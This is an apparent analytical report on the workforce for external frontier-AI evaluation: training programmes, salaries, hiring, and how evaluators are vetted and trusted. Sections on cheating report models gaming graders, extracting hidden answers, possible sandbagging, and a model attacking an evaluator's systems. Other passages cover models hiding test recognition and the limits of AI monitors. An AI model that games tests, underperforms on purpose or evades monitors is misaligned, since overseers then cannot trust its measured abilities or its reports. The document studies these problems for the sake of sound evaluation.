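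Contracts and investment let an organisation hire on the basis of expected income. The drawback is that staff work on what customers will pay for, as Apollo's decision to build a monitoring product shows. A team that grows this way may become very good at building tests quickly or writing monitoring software, but get little practice in following up odd results that no customer asked it to investigate.

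Government funding can pay for faster growth. AISI added an average of about 50 technical staff a year in its first two years, roughly five times Apollo's usual pace. Civil servants may also have access to classified weapons knowledge that private testers can't get. But they are less likely to know a developer's internal systems well, unless they used to work for that developer.

Converting existing firms adds the most people in the shortest time but the least skill in testing frontier models. An acquisition can bring in hundreds of people at once, but they already worked in AI, and many will keep doing other work. Ordinary security auditors and penetration testers already know to keep evidence and distrust what clients say, but they still have to learn elicitation. A firm could sell evaluations for some time before a customer noticed that its staff didn't know how to do them.

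How long newcomers take to become useful is uncertain. Apollo reported in 2024 that its recruits were typically ready to contribute to core projects within one or two weeks, compared with six months in the rough timetable for the Illinois audits. But Apollo chose its recruits carefully and placed one or two at a time alongside experienced colleagues. A firm that moved 50 auditors into AI at once would have far fewer experienced people for each newcomer.

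Combining routes may work better than relying on one. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for audits that need more kinds of expertise than one organisation has. A certification firm could examine records and procedures while a specialist group tests the model. Someone would still have to judge from both sets of findings whether the company is safe, and few people have experience of both kinds of work.

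### Coordination, and how mature the field is

Two new organisations are trying to set common expectations. Evaluation groups including Transluce and METR formed the AI Evaluator Forum in late 2025, and its main product so far is AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators should work. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI studies how auditing should work but doesn't audit companies itself, and it led the writing of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

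In that paper, Brundage and colleagues judge that frontier AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Most assessments, they write, rely on public information and products. They place the best current practice at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which they recommend as a starting point for all frontier developers. They say the leading companies should soon aim for the second level, which would require auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine risk across the whole company.

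The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who helped to rate their own field and stand to gain if developers buy more audits. Their low rating of current practice is therefore fairly credible, but the paper's claim that a largely private system of auditors is the best remedy warrants more caution.

The embedded assessments have since moved partway towards the second level. METR and Apollo are getting more confidential information than outside testers usually had in 2025, and they can check some of a developer's claims independently. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI, but OpenAI's first four embedded assessors all work mainly on unintended behaviour. None of them is assessing whether a foreign government could steal the models, or what heavy use does to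 people.

The institutions around the evaluators have changed less. Brundage and colleagues called for a programme to accredit auditors by grade and speciality, and for an "auditor of auditors" like the American body that oversees accounting firms. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues said that the bodies that would set standards, accredit evaluators and settle disputes were still only beginning to form, and concluded that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few valuable companies. They also objected that current plans concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Evaluating those uses would require people who understand employment or medicine as well as AI, which would worsen the shortage of qualified people, at least at first.

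States have begun to set up schemes for recognising auditors. Kalkar and colleagues report that both of California's 2025 bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, have now passed. Under SB 813, the state designates private bodies as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Auditors have until 2029 to join AB 1405's register. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may select up to five such organisations. California's deadline for IVOs to obtain their designation is 2028, so the companies that promised to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 have to choose one without the help of that designation.

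## What does an evaluator need to know, and how do people learn it?

An external evaluation team needs a mix of skills, because no single qualification covers all the work. It needs people who can run large models, design sound tests, draw out a model's hidden abilities, and notice when it cheats or recognises that it is being tested. It also needs specialists in the harm under study, someone who can question a company's account of its own practices, and someone who can explain the findings to the people who must act on them.

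### What the work demands

Much of the work is software engineering. In its job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for strong engineers who understand the infrastructure that tests run on. It explains that it can't yet run evaluations with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would require. Bad engineering also spoils results. If a tool the model relies on breaks halfway through a task, the model fails and looks less capable than it is. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* therefore urges evaluators to check transcripts, the step-by-step records of test runs, for tool faults and refusals.

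Evaluators also need to understand network security so they can keep the model contained. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out the worst the models can do, so a tester who lacks this knowledge could cause the kind of harm the test was meant to measure.

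Designing a test takes a different kind of training, closer to psychology or statistics than to programming. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to check both that a test measures what it claims to (construct validity) and that its conditions resemble real use (ecological validity). For example, METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI agent attempted a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic check but very rarely passed a manual review. Anyone who read only the automatic scores would have concluded that the agent could do a programmer's job. Brundage and colleagues also recommend writing down the questions and the criteria for success before seeing any results, so that evaluators can't adjust them afterwards to fit the results.

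Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, and so can "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly. Evaluators can't always rule these out by testing alone. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* describes several checks against badly underestimating the model, many of which relied on specific assurances from OpenAI. Deciding which assurances to ask for and how far to trust the answers is closer to an auditor's skill than a programmer's. That skill includes interviewing staff, comparing written policy with what people do, and interpreting refusals. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

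Subject specialists catch errors that a good engineer may miss. In one of CAISI's cyber tests, models were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server. Some instead crashed the server with a generic attack, and the automatic grader accepted that as a solution. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that at least 4.8% of the logs from this test contained a success that came from cheating. A security professional would see that crashing a server takes much less skill than breaking into it.

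The last skill is writing a conclusion that goes no further than the evidence. Suppose a team spends three weeks testing a model through its ordinary interface and finds no sign that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. The report should state that finding, along with the length of the test and the type of access, and shouldn't shorten it to "the model is safe". Brundage and colleagues want each report to list what the auditors left out and why. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds that a team without some relevant expertise should explain how the gap limits its conclusions. This may need to be a rule because admitting such a gap is commercially awkward for an evaluator.

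### Models that cheat

Cheating has become a routine problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI searched its cyber tests for such behaviour and found that every model it examined had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, was 14.1%.

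Questioning a model and reading its written reasoning don't reliably reveal cheating. When AISI asked models about what they had done, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI now uses another AI model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff read transcripts before it publishes any capability result. The institute tested this monitor against examples that people had already identified, and it warns that the monitor still misses some cases.

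In one incident, AISI mistakenly set up a cyber task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A team that looked only at the score would have seen an ordinary failure and missed both the broken task and the attack.

### A misread test: GPT-5.6 Sol

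METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on an evaluator's judgement. METR was measuring the model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The test used more than 100 software tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

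| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

In a simplified example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. The first figure implies a time horizon below eight hours, and the other two imply one above. When a test has few long tasks, how the evaluator scores a handful of cheating attempts can change the final estimate substantially.

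An evaluator who trusted the automatic grader would have reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks, 24 times the figure from METR's usual method. That could have set off a false alarm about AI that can do AI research unaided. But the lowest figure may mislead too, because it counts every cheating attempt as a failure, and the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if METR had closed off the shortcut. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this figure put the new model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting range is more than five years of full-time work.

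METR published all three estimates but said it considered none of them robust. It then looked at the long-term trend in AI capabilities and the results of other tests that OpenAI had shared, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. It concluded that the model wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. This seems a sensible way to handle a failed measurement, but it meant METR's conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

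The model's bad behaviour was also easy to misread. METR found it somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which suggested that the company's monitoring could catch worse misconduct. METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In Apollo's similarly ambiguous results, GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. This could mean that it was worse at recognising tests or that it recognised them without saying so, though a beginner would probably record the drop as an improvement.

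### What a course can teach

The best evidence on teaching comes from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a five-week course in London that spends one week on evaluations. Students learn to work out how a model could cause harm, write test questions, build AI agents and use Inspect, AISI's testing software. ARENA asked its 26 graduates in June 2026 to rate their confidence in evaluations out of 10, and the average had risen from 3.7 to 7.3. They also estimated that learning the evaluations material on their own would have taken 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for the reinforcement learning material.

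So the mechanics seem quick to learn, with or without a course, but judging the quality of a test is harder. Some of the same students wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to choose a baseline and decide whether a difference is statistically significant. They also said the exercises gave them less immediate feedback than those in earlier weeks. Their confidence ratings may therefore overstate their skill, because someone who can't yet recognise a weak test may feel confident after building one.

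A course can teach programming, statistics, experimental design and the standard methods of elicitation. It could also teach students to spot known kinds of cheating by models, by giving them old transcripts, some with cheating and some without. This would prepare them less well for the next model, which may cheat in ways nobody has seen. Biology and computer security can be taught too, but they take years to learn, so it's probably faster to teach evaluation to people who already know them.

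Judging a company's practices is the hardest part to learn outside a real engagement. Students can study a published safety document, but they can't question the engineer who wrote it, compare it with confidential records, or discover that the answer they need is in a system nobody mentioned. They also don't have to tell a developer, days before a launch, that a result is unreliable and the test must be rerun. People learn to do these things by working alongside someone who has done them before.

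METR's hiring process emphasizes practice. Applicants usually do some combination of coding tests, paid take-home tasks and interviews, often followed by a trial of about two days in METR's office.

### The training routes in 2026

MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, is the largest of the main training routes. It pairs each fellow with a mentor from a developer, an evaluation group or another research organisation. A newer programme in Valencia, Spain, teaches evaluation as an academic subject. Its founders wanted to relieve a shortage of experts at AI safety institutes and research labs, according to *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, a participant's account (Mason-Williams, 2026).

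| | MATS | ARENA | Valencia programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake in 2026 | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants (summer) | 27 starters from 571 applicants (summer) | 40 from over 600 |
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks, often with an extension | 5 weeks | 5 months, ending with a week in Valencia |
| Content | Supervised research | Programming, interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations | Psychometrics, statistics, AI, human-computer interaction |
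| Money | $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing (summer), plus housing and meals | £817,200 grant in 2025 | Free to participants |
| Career results | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field, according to MATS | 6 of 26 had jobs lined up, all arranged before the course | Too recent to judge |

All three turn away more than nine applicants in ten, so lack of interest isn't limiting the supply of evaluators. MATS is expanding fastest. It moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, and if each took 120 people, it would train 360 a year, five times the 72 posts in the illustrative estimate. According to MATS, over 80% of fellows also receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which gives them much more supervised practice than the initial fellowship does.

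These totals overstate the number of new evaluators, though. Eight of ARENA's 26 graduates already worked in AI safety or had come from other fellowships, so adding the programmes together counts some people twice. MATS trains people for many jobs, and its fellows work on theory, policy and forecasting as well as experiments. Many of its mentors work for the developers that external evaluators are supposed to test.

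Earlier in 2026, MATS said that, by its own count, about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research. It now puts the first figure at 75% for alumni from before 2026. Neither the 80% nor the 75% separates external evaluators from developers' own staff. A 2025 survey of alumni doesn't clearly show how many became external evaluators either. MATS warns in its analysis of the survey that the 123 people who chose to answer were probably the more successful ones. The results also put 94% of respondents from one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier developers, which is possible only if the two categories overlap almost completely.

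The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. They most often cited better research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Credentials and contacts together came up more often than skill. Employers may therefore be using the fellowship partly to identify able people, many of whom would have done well without it.

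ARENA is more candid, reporting that all six of the graduates with confirmed jobs had received their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, and ARENA credits the course with starting two of those applications. It collected these answers on or around the last day, so more jobs may have followed. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records the grant of £817,200. If it paid for three cohorts of 28 people, the cost would be a little under £10,000 per person. That is cheap compared with an evaluator's salary, but after five weeks graduates are only ready to start learning the job.

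Most people with established careers can't spend months in Berkeley or London. In 2025, a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne used ARENA's materials over 14 full Saturdays, with independent study during the week. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that 19 of the course's 21 participants finished. A similar format could suit security testers and auditors who want to retrain without leaving their jobs.

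Specialists can also enter the field through paid task-writing. METR's *Task Development Engineer* advertised remote contract work writing new tasks, checking that existing ones are solvable and correctly specified, and "baselining", or doing tasks themselves to provide a human comparison. Contractors learn test design by finding out why a task is unfair or impossible, and METR gets their professional knowledge without hiring them full time. But contractors who see only the tasks learn little about how to question a developer.

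Working inside an evaluation group teaches more of the job. METR's *Platform Engineer Intern* describes a placement in Berkeley from 31 August to 18 December 2026 that could lead to a permanent post. METR said it cared more about whether applicants learned quickly than about their experience. The placement pays $150 an hour, or about $96,000 for a full-time intern over 16 weeks, not including the cost of supervisors' time. Few nonprofits could afford many placements at that rate.

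Public red-teaming competitions and bug bounties, which pay people for flaws they find, are open to people who would never get into a fellowship. They give participants practice at attacking safeguards and a record of success that employers can check. People disagree about how well this transfers to other evaluation work. At the 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, argued that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, thought AI was harder to evaluate because its behaviour varies from one run to the next and it's difficult to trace how it causes harm. Both can be right, since a competition rewards getting past a filter once, while an evaluator has to estimate how often that would happen and how much damage it would do.

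### How broad should the expertise be?

Chowdhury has since taken the argument further in the paper written with Kalkar and others. They argue that technical skill is too narrow a basis for the profession. In their view, the danger of an AI system depends on where people use it. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use may need an independent evaluation. A test of the model alone won't show whether the screening is fair or whether managers overrule the model when it makes mistakes.

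They therefore want teams that can interview people, run controlled experiments and analyse social effects, along with specialists in the field where the system is used. For accessibility, they cite a proposal for red teams that include people with disabilities and for tests in homes and workplaces. They also worry that today's evaluators may overlook the same things as developers' staff because the two groups share friends, professional networks and assumptions. The training routes partly support this concern. MATS's mentors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ARENA's speakers in summer 2026 came largely from developers, AISI and Apollo.

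One argument for specialising in catastrophic risks is the shortage of experts. If a specialist in AI sabotage spends a month on recruitment software, hardly anyone else can do the work they put aside. Unfair recruitment software also leaves complaints, hiring records and court cases that employment lawyers and statisticians already know how to examine, whereas a model that could help someone start a pandemic might leave no evidence until it was too late. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, METR needed detailed knowledge of its own tasks to recognise that apparent successes were exploits, which also suggests that evaluators need specialised knowledge. Even in the survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents considered technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification.

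However, specialists in catastrophic risk have their own reasons to hire social scientists. An uplift study is an experiment on people, and someone has to recruit comparable groups and make sure that the group without the model doesn't secretly use it. Finding out whether employees feel able to report safety problems takes skilled interviewing. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, have worked for more than a century on how to tell whether a test measures what it is meant to. A frontier evaluation team that hired only machine learning engineers would be worse at running these experiments, interviewing employees and checking its tests.

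That is a good reason to mix disciplines within a team, but a weaker reason to ask every team to cover every harm. Kalkar and colleagues partly accept this point and propose that an oversight body, which need not be part of government, approve evaluators for defined kinds of work. A group approved to assess AI tutors then wouldn't automatically be approved to assess cyber capabilities. Groups that lack some of the necessary expertise could work together under one accountable lead, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend for frontier audits.

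The main remaining dispute is over who should get the next round of money for training. Most places on the main training routes now go to people who want to work on advanced AI and its most severe risks. ARENA selects applicants for programming ability and for how likely they are to go into AI safety. MATS has seven tracks, including one for systems security and one for biosecurity that it added in autumn 2026, but none for medicine, education or employment.

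## Why are qualified evaluators hard to hire and keep?

Evaluation groups are mostly short of experienced people, so they report that they can't find enough staff even though the main training programmes turn away more than nine applicants in ten. In August 2026 Business Insider reported that METR, the best-known case, was struggling to recruit while offering up to $503,000 a year. According to a Chinese retelling of the report by 金融界, Beth Barnes said that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money, but that there weren't enough suitable people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, and that he would be very happy to see the field grow tenfold.

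METR's job pages confirm the salary but don't show that any post stayed empty. METR (2026) offered base pay of $285,548 to $503,116 for a "member of technical staff", and more for exceptional researchers. METR posted the advert in March and was still offering about the same range in August for its evaluation execution post. But it had merged its adverts for researchers into one, so it could have hired several people while the advert stayed up. The evidence that hiring is difficult is therefore mainly what Barnes and her colleagues have said. Barnes had little reason to exaggerate, since telling donors that money isn't the problem makes it harder to raise more.

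In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still looking for funding and said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026.

The $503,000 figure is less remarkable given the salaries METR has advertised. In 2024, it offered up to $420,000 for research engineers and up to $555,000 for someone to lead the building of evaluations. The maximum was $450,000 for both *Research Stream Lead*, from December 2025, and *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, from March 2026. METR advertised the highest range in August 2026, for a specialist in investigating computer break-ins. A hostile blog post, *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), quotes that salary.

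| Advertised | Post at METR | Base pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| 2024 | Leader for building evaluations | $209,000–$555,000 |
| December 2025 | Research stream lead | $250,000–$450,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of technical staff, research | $250,000–$450,000 |
| By June 2026 | Member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 |
| August 2026 | Cyberforensics specialist | $402,048–$578,583 |

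The posts differ, so the table is only a rough guide to how pay has changed. Of the two general technical posts from 2026, the later one had a 14% higher minimum and a 12% higher maximum. Employers that can't find people usually offer more, so these figures fit what Barnes said.

They also suggest that the illustrative cost of $400,000 per evaluator was too low. The middle of METR's main range is about $394,000 before benefits, equipment or office space. AVERI, which studies auditing, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, 72 evaluators would cost $33 million a year.

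### Why experienced people are scarce

Developers want the same engineers and researchers as evaluators do, and can pay them partly in shares. METR's *Careers* describes METR's base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. Chris Painter, METR's president, says much the same but acknowledges that METR can't offer equity. Suppose a developer matches METR's salary and adds $1 million in shares, paid out over four years. If the shares triple in value, they are worth $750,000 per year, and METR would have to more than double its highest salary to match the offer.

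Equity probably explains a good deal, but Painter thinks some developer staff would give it up. He told Business Insider that more of them might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July warning that AI may be advancing faster than people can control it. If one in 18 of them became an external evaluator, they would fill all 72 posts. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, and many signatories must have skills that evaluators don't need. Painter's prediction will be easier to judge in 2027, when companies are preparing for the Illinois audits.

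A second obstacle is that much of the most useful experience comes from working at a developer. The right mix of skills can also be rare. In the passages Ottenheimer quotes from *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, METR asks for someone who can trace an intruder through cloud systems, build AI tools to sort transcripts, and write findings that stand up to scrutiny from company boards and governments. Plenty of security investigators can trace an intruder this way, but few have also studied how AI agents deceive people.

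Embedded assessments will give more outsiders this experience, but they may also make evaluators easier to poach. After four months at OpenAI, an evaluator from Apollo will know the company's systems, and its managers will have seen the evaluator at work, which tells them more than a job interview would. A one- or two-year ban on joining the company would reduce the temptation, but it might also put off applicants who want to keep that option open.

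Senior staff are scarce partly because they have to both do the work and teach it. In its March advert for researchers, METR wanted people who could judge work on several problems, give useful feedback and notice early when something was going wrong. The six people it placed at Anthropic were nearly a quarter of its technical staff, which leaves fewer to train newcomers in Berkeley.

New laws could add to evaluators' workload. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. If each evaluation took as long as Apollo's project at OpenAI, a team would finish one just as the next was due, so every developer covered by the law would need a permanent team. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, told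 Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the questions about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though she didn't think the difficulty was insurmountable.

Conflict rules also exclude some former developer staff, and stricter rules exclude more of them. An evaluator who can't assess OpenAI can still work at the other five signatories of the Accord, but one who is barred from owning shares in any developer must sell any they hold before starting. Rules can also apply to whole organisations. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Ohio bill that would create a voluntary licence for evaluators that show they are independent of the AI industry.

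Location is a smaller obstacle. METR expects technical staff to be in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, which rules out people who can't move there. It does have one advantage over developers in hiring from abroad, because as a nonprofit it can hire foreign recruits without the lottery for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers.

### Why governments find it harder

Government institutes can't compete for staff on salary in the same way. The maximum on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, apart from some special arrangements, and METR's lowest salary for technical staff is now 46% higher. In 2025, AISI advertised technical salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, so its best-paid specialists also earned less than METR's minimum.

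Low pay doesn't fully explain why evaluators are hard to hire, because AISI still hired quickly. It could offer early access to many companies' models and a chance to influence government policy, and London salaries are generally lower than those in San Francisco. Limits on pay may matter more for keeping people. After two years at AISI, a specialist is worth much more to a developer or a private evaluator, but the institute has little room to raise their pay.

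Security clearance causes further delay. People who work with classified information about weapons need it, and the checks can take months. Foreign citizens often can't get it, which is a serious handicap in a field that recruits internationally. An applicant with an offer from a developer may not wait, though it isn't clear how many candidates the institutes lose this way.

Lawmakers may soon give governments more of this work. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and a colleague were drafting a bill under which the government would do some evaluations until enough private organisations could take over. A draft federal bill from June 2026, which Kalkar and colleagues also describe, would have CAISI license private evaluators. To decide who deserves a licence, CAISI would need staff who could do evaluations themselves, and would have to hire them from the same small group.

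### Who moves where

AI researchers have been moving to industry for a long time. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Universities and public institutes therefore recruit from a minority of new PhDs, although this doesn't show that universities have fewer AI researchers than before, since the number of PhDs also grew.

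There is no comparable count for evaluators, only individual cases. Barnes and AISI's Geoffrey Irving both came from developers, while Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

Evaluators also hire from one another. Ryan Greenblatt worked for METR on contract during the Hugging Face investigation and later moved there from Redwood (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

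### What more money from developers would do

If developers start paying for evaluations on a large scale, the money could bring new people into the field. A security engineer who ignored evaluation when it offered one-year grants might retrain for a stable career, and a consultancy could train staff if it expected regular contracts. The money could instead go mostly toward competing for existing evaluators.

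Suppose the field has 100 evaluators who cost $400,000 each, for a total of $40 million. New money raises the cost of each to $480,000 and attracts five more people, bringing the total to $50.4 million. Spending rises by about a quarter, but buyers get only 5% more evaluation, because $8 million of the extra $10.4 million pays for raises for the original 100 and only $2.4 million pays for newcomers. The raises may still help by keeping some evaluators from leaving for developers.

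Groups that refuse developers' money would suffer most from such a rise. METR takes none, so donors would have to fund any increase. A 15% raise for 25 technical staff at the middle of its current pay range would cost about $1.5 million a year. METR could probably raise that, since Barnes says money isn't the constraint, but a smaller nonprofit might not. AISI would need government approval to pay more. Evaluators that rely most on developers' money could therefore draw staff away from more financially independent ones.

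METR's pay rises came before the developers' promises in September, so they aren't evidence that this has begun. The previous jobs of new recruits would be better evidence. The field would be growing if most of them came from computer security, biology, universities or developers, but mostly moving people around if they came mainly from METR, Apollo, Redwood or AISI. Researchers could also compare pay with the total number of evaluators across all the groups. A steep rise in pay with little change in numbers would point to crowding out, especially if nonprofits and public institutes were also losing staff faster than before.

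More money will probably affect junior and senior hiring differently. There are plenty of able applicants for junior posts, so it should add people fairly quickly. Experienced team leaders take more than a year to develop, so until today's recruits gain that experience, much of the extra money for senior posts will go on higher pay. Developers could limit the damage by paying for traineeships along with each assessment, so that each contract adds evaluators to the field.

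### How much of the work can AI agents do?

AI already does part of an evaluator's job, including much of AISI's first round of grading. METR wants its cyberforensics specialist to build systems that use models to sort transcripts, group similar behaviour and look for deception. METR may also use automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts to study how far AI is speeding up AI research, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

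It is hard to say how many evaluators this saves. METR found that many software developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes it difficult to measure how long each task takes. The same problem would affect measurements of evaluators' productivity. The savings are probably largest in writing code, repeating tests and searching long records, and smaller in deciding what to test, questioning a company's staff and choosing which assurances to believe.

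The Hugging Face investigation is the best-documented attempt to use AI agents for the harder parts of the job. According to Ottenheimer's summary of the report, the agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to point out the important findings, and they uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. The investigators acknowledged that they had to defer to their AI assistants "to a substantial extent". Ottenheimer values the model use at roughly $400,000, about a year's pay for one of METR's technical staff.

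OpenAI donated those credits, and the investigators spent them on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Ottenheimer points out that, by their own account, their method would not have protected them if that model had deceived them. His post is scathing about METR in general, but this criticism is fair.

A model that is hiding something could leave the worst transcripts out of its summary or describe an attack as a technical fault. A model might also mislead investigators unintentionally. If training has taught a developer's models to treat some kinds of rule-breaking as normal, one of them may not report that behavior in another. The developer also controls which version of the model the evaluator receives, and can change it during the evaluation.

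Using another company's model would reduce some of these risks, but the developer would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. An evaluator could keep the records private by running an openly available model on its own computers or the developer's. Such models are less capable than the best private ones and may miss more. Having two unrelated models read the same records and sending their disagreements to a person would help, but both models could miss the same thing.

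A developer's model can also make a test too easy. Axios reports that when EquiStamp's Chris Canal worried about having to buy unpublished software flaws for a cyber test, one frontier developer told him its model could search for new ones. That might save a lot of money, but a test made up only of flaws the model had found would contain nothing beyond its ability, so it would be a poor way to discover the model's limits or compare it with a stronger one.

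People can check whether an AI assistant is missing things, but this takes time. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 transcripts and reports no misconduct, but 1% of them contain some. A person who reads 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one bad case. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours. If only 0.1% are bad, the person must read about 3,000 transcripts for the same chance, which takes 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. These figures assume the reader recognises misconduct on seeing it, which takes experience. Evaluators can do a quicker check by planting known examples among the transcripts to see whether the assistant finds them, but this works only for kinds of misconduct they have already thought of.

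Automation could worsen the shortage of senior staff if groups use it carelessly. Newcomers learn to recognize a broken test or a cheating model partly by reading transcripts and grading answers, and groups are handing these tasks to AI. A group that stops giving this work to juniors may need fewer of them now but have nobody to promote in three years. Having trainees do the human checks on the AI's work would preserve some of this training, provided a senior colleague had time to review the results with them.

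## How do developers and the public judge whether an evaluator can be trusted?

A developer wants to know that an evaluator will keep its secrets and can test dangerous abilities without hurting anyone, while the public wants to know whether the evaluator is good at the work and free to report bad news. The developer can make its own enquiries before signing a contract, but most other people can't, so they depend on reputation, published rules or somebody else's approval. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), in which 67% of Americans viewed such bodies favourably, though this general support doesn't help people judge a particular evaluator.

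The two kinds of trust conflict most clearly over former employees. A developer knows how a former employee handled confidential material and won't have to explain how its systems work. Outsiders may see the same history as a reason for doubt, because the evaluator may still own shares, be judging a friend's work, or hope to return. A statistician from a university has fewer ties, but the developer has less reason to trust them with an unreleased model. A past job doesn't prove bias in either direction. Some people leave a developer because they dislike how it handles safety, and they may judge it more harshly than a stranger would.

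Developers and the public both want safe testing. If a cyber test gets out of control, the victims may have no connection to the developer, as happened several times in 2026.

### How evaluators vet staff and protect secrets

An incident in April 2026 shows why developers are nervous about outsiders. Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, citing Bloomberg, says a small group got in through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, one of the contractor's workers allegedly used their access to break in and then let colleagues use the model. Anthropic confirmed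 it was investigating. An evaluator's employee could do the same, possibly with a model that has fewer safeguards.

A confidentiality agreement binds the evaluator's organisation, which must make sure its staff comply. METR has published the most detail about how it does this. It checks new hires' backgrounds and references and trains each of them individually, using mock questioning to practise deflecting sensitive questions. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. It warns staff about mistakes that a careful person could easily make, such as putting a company's name in a calendar entry shown on a screen outside a meeting room. Staff also shouldn't confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because someone who hears "no" about four companies can guess the answer for the fifth.

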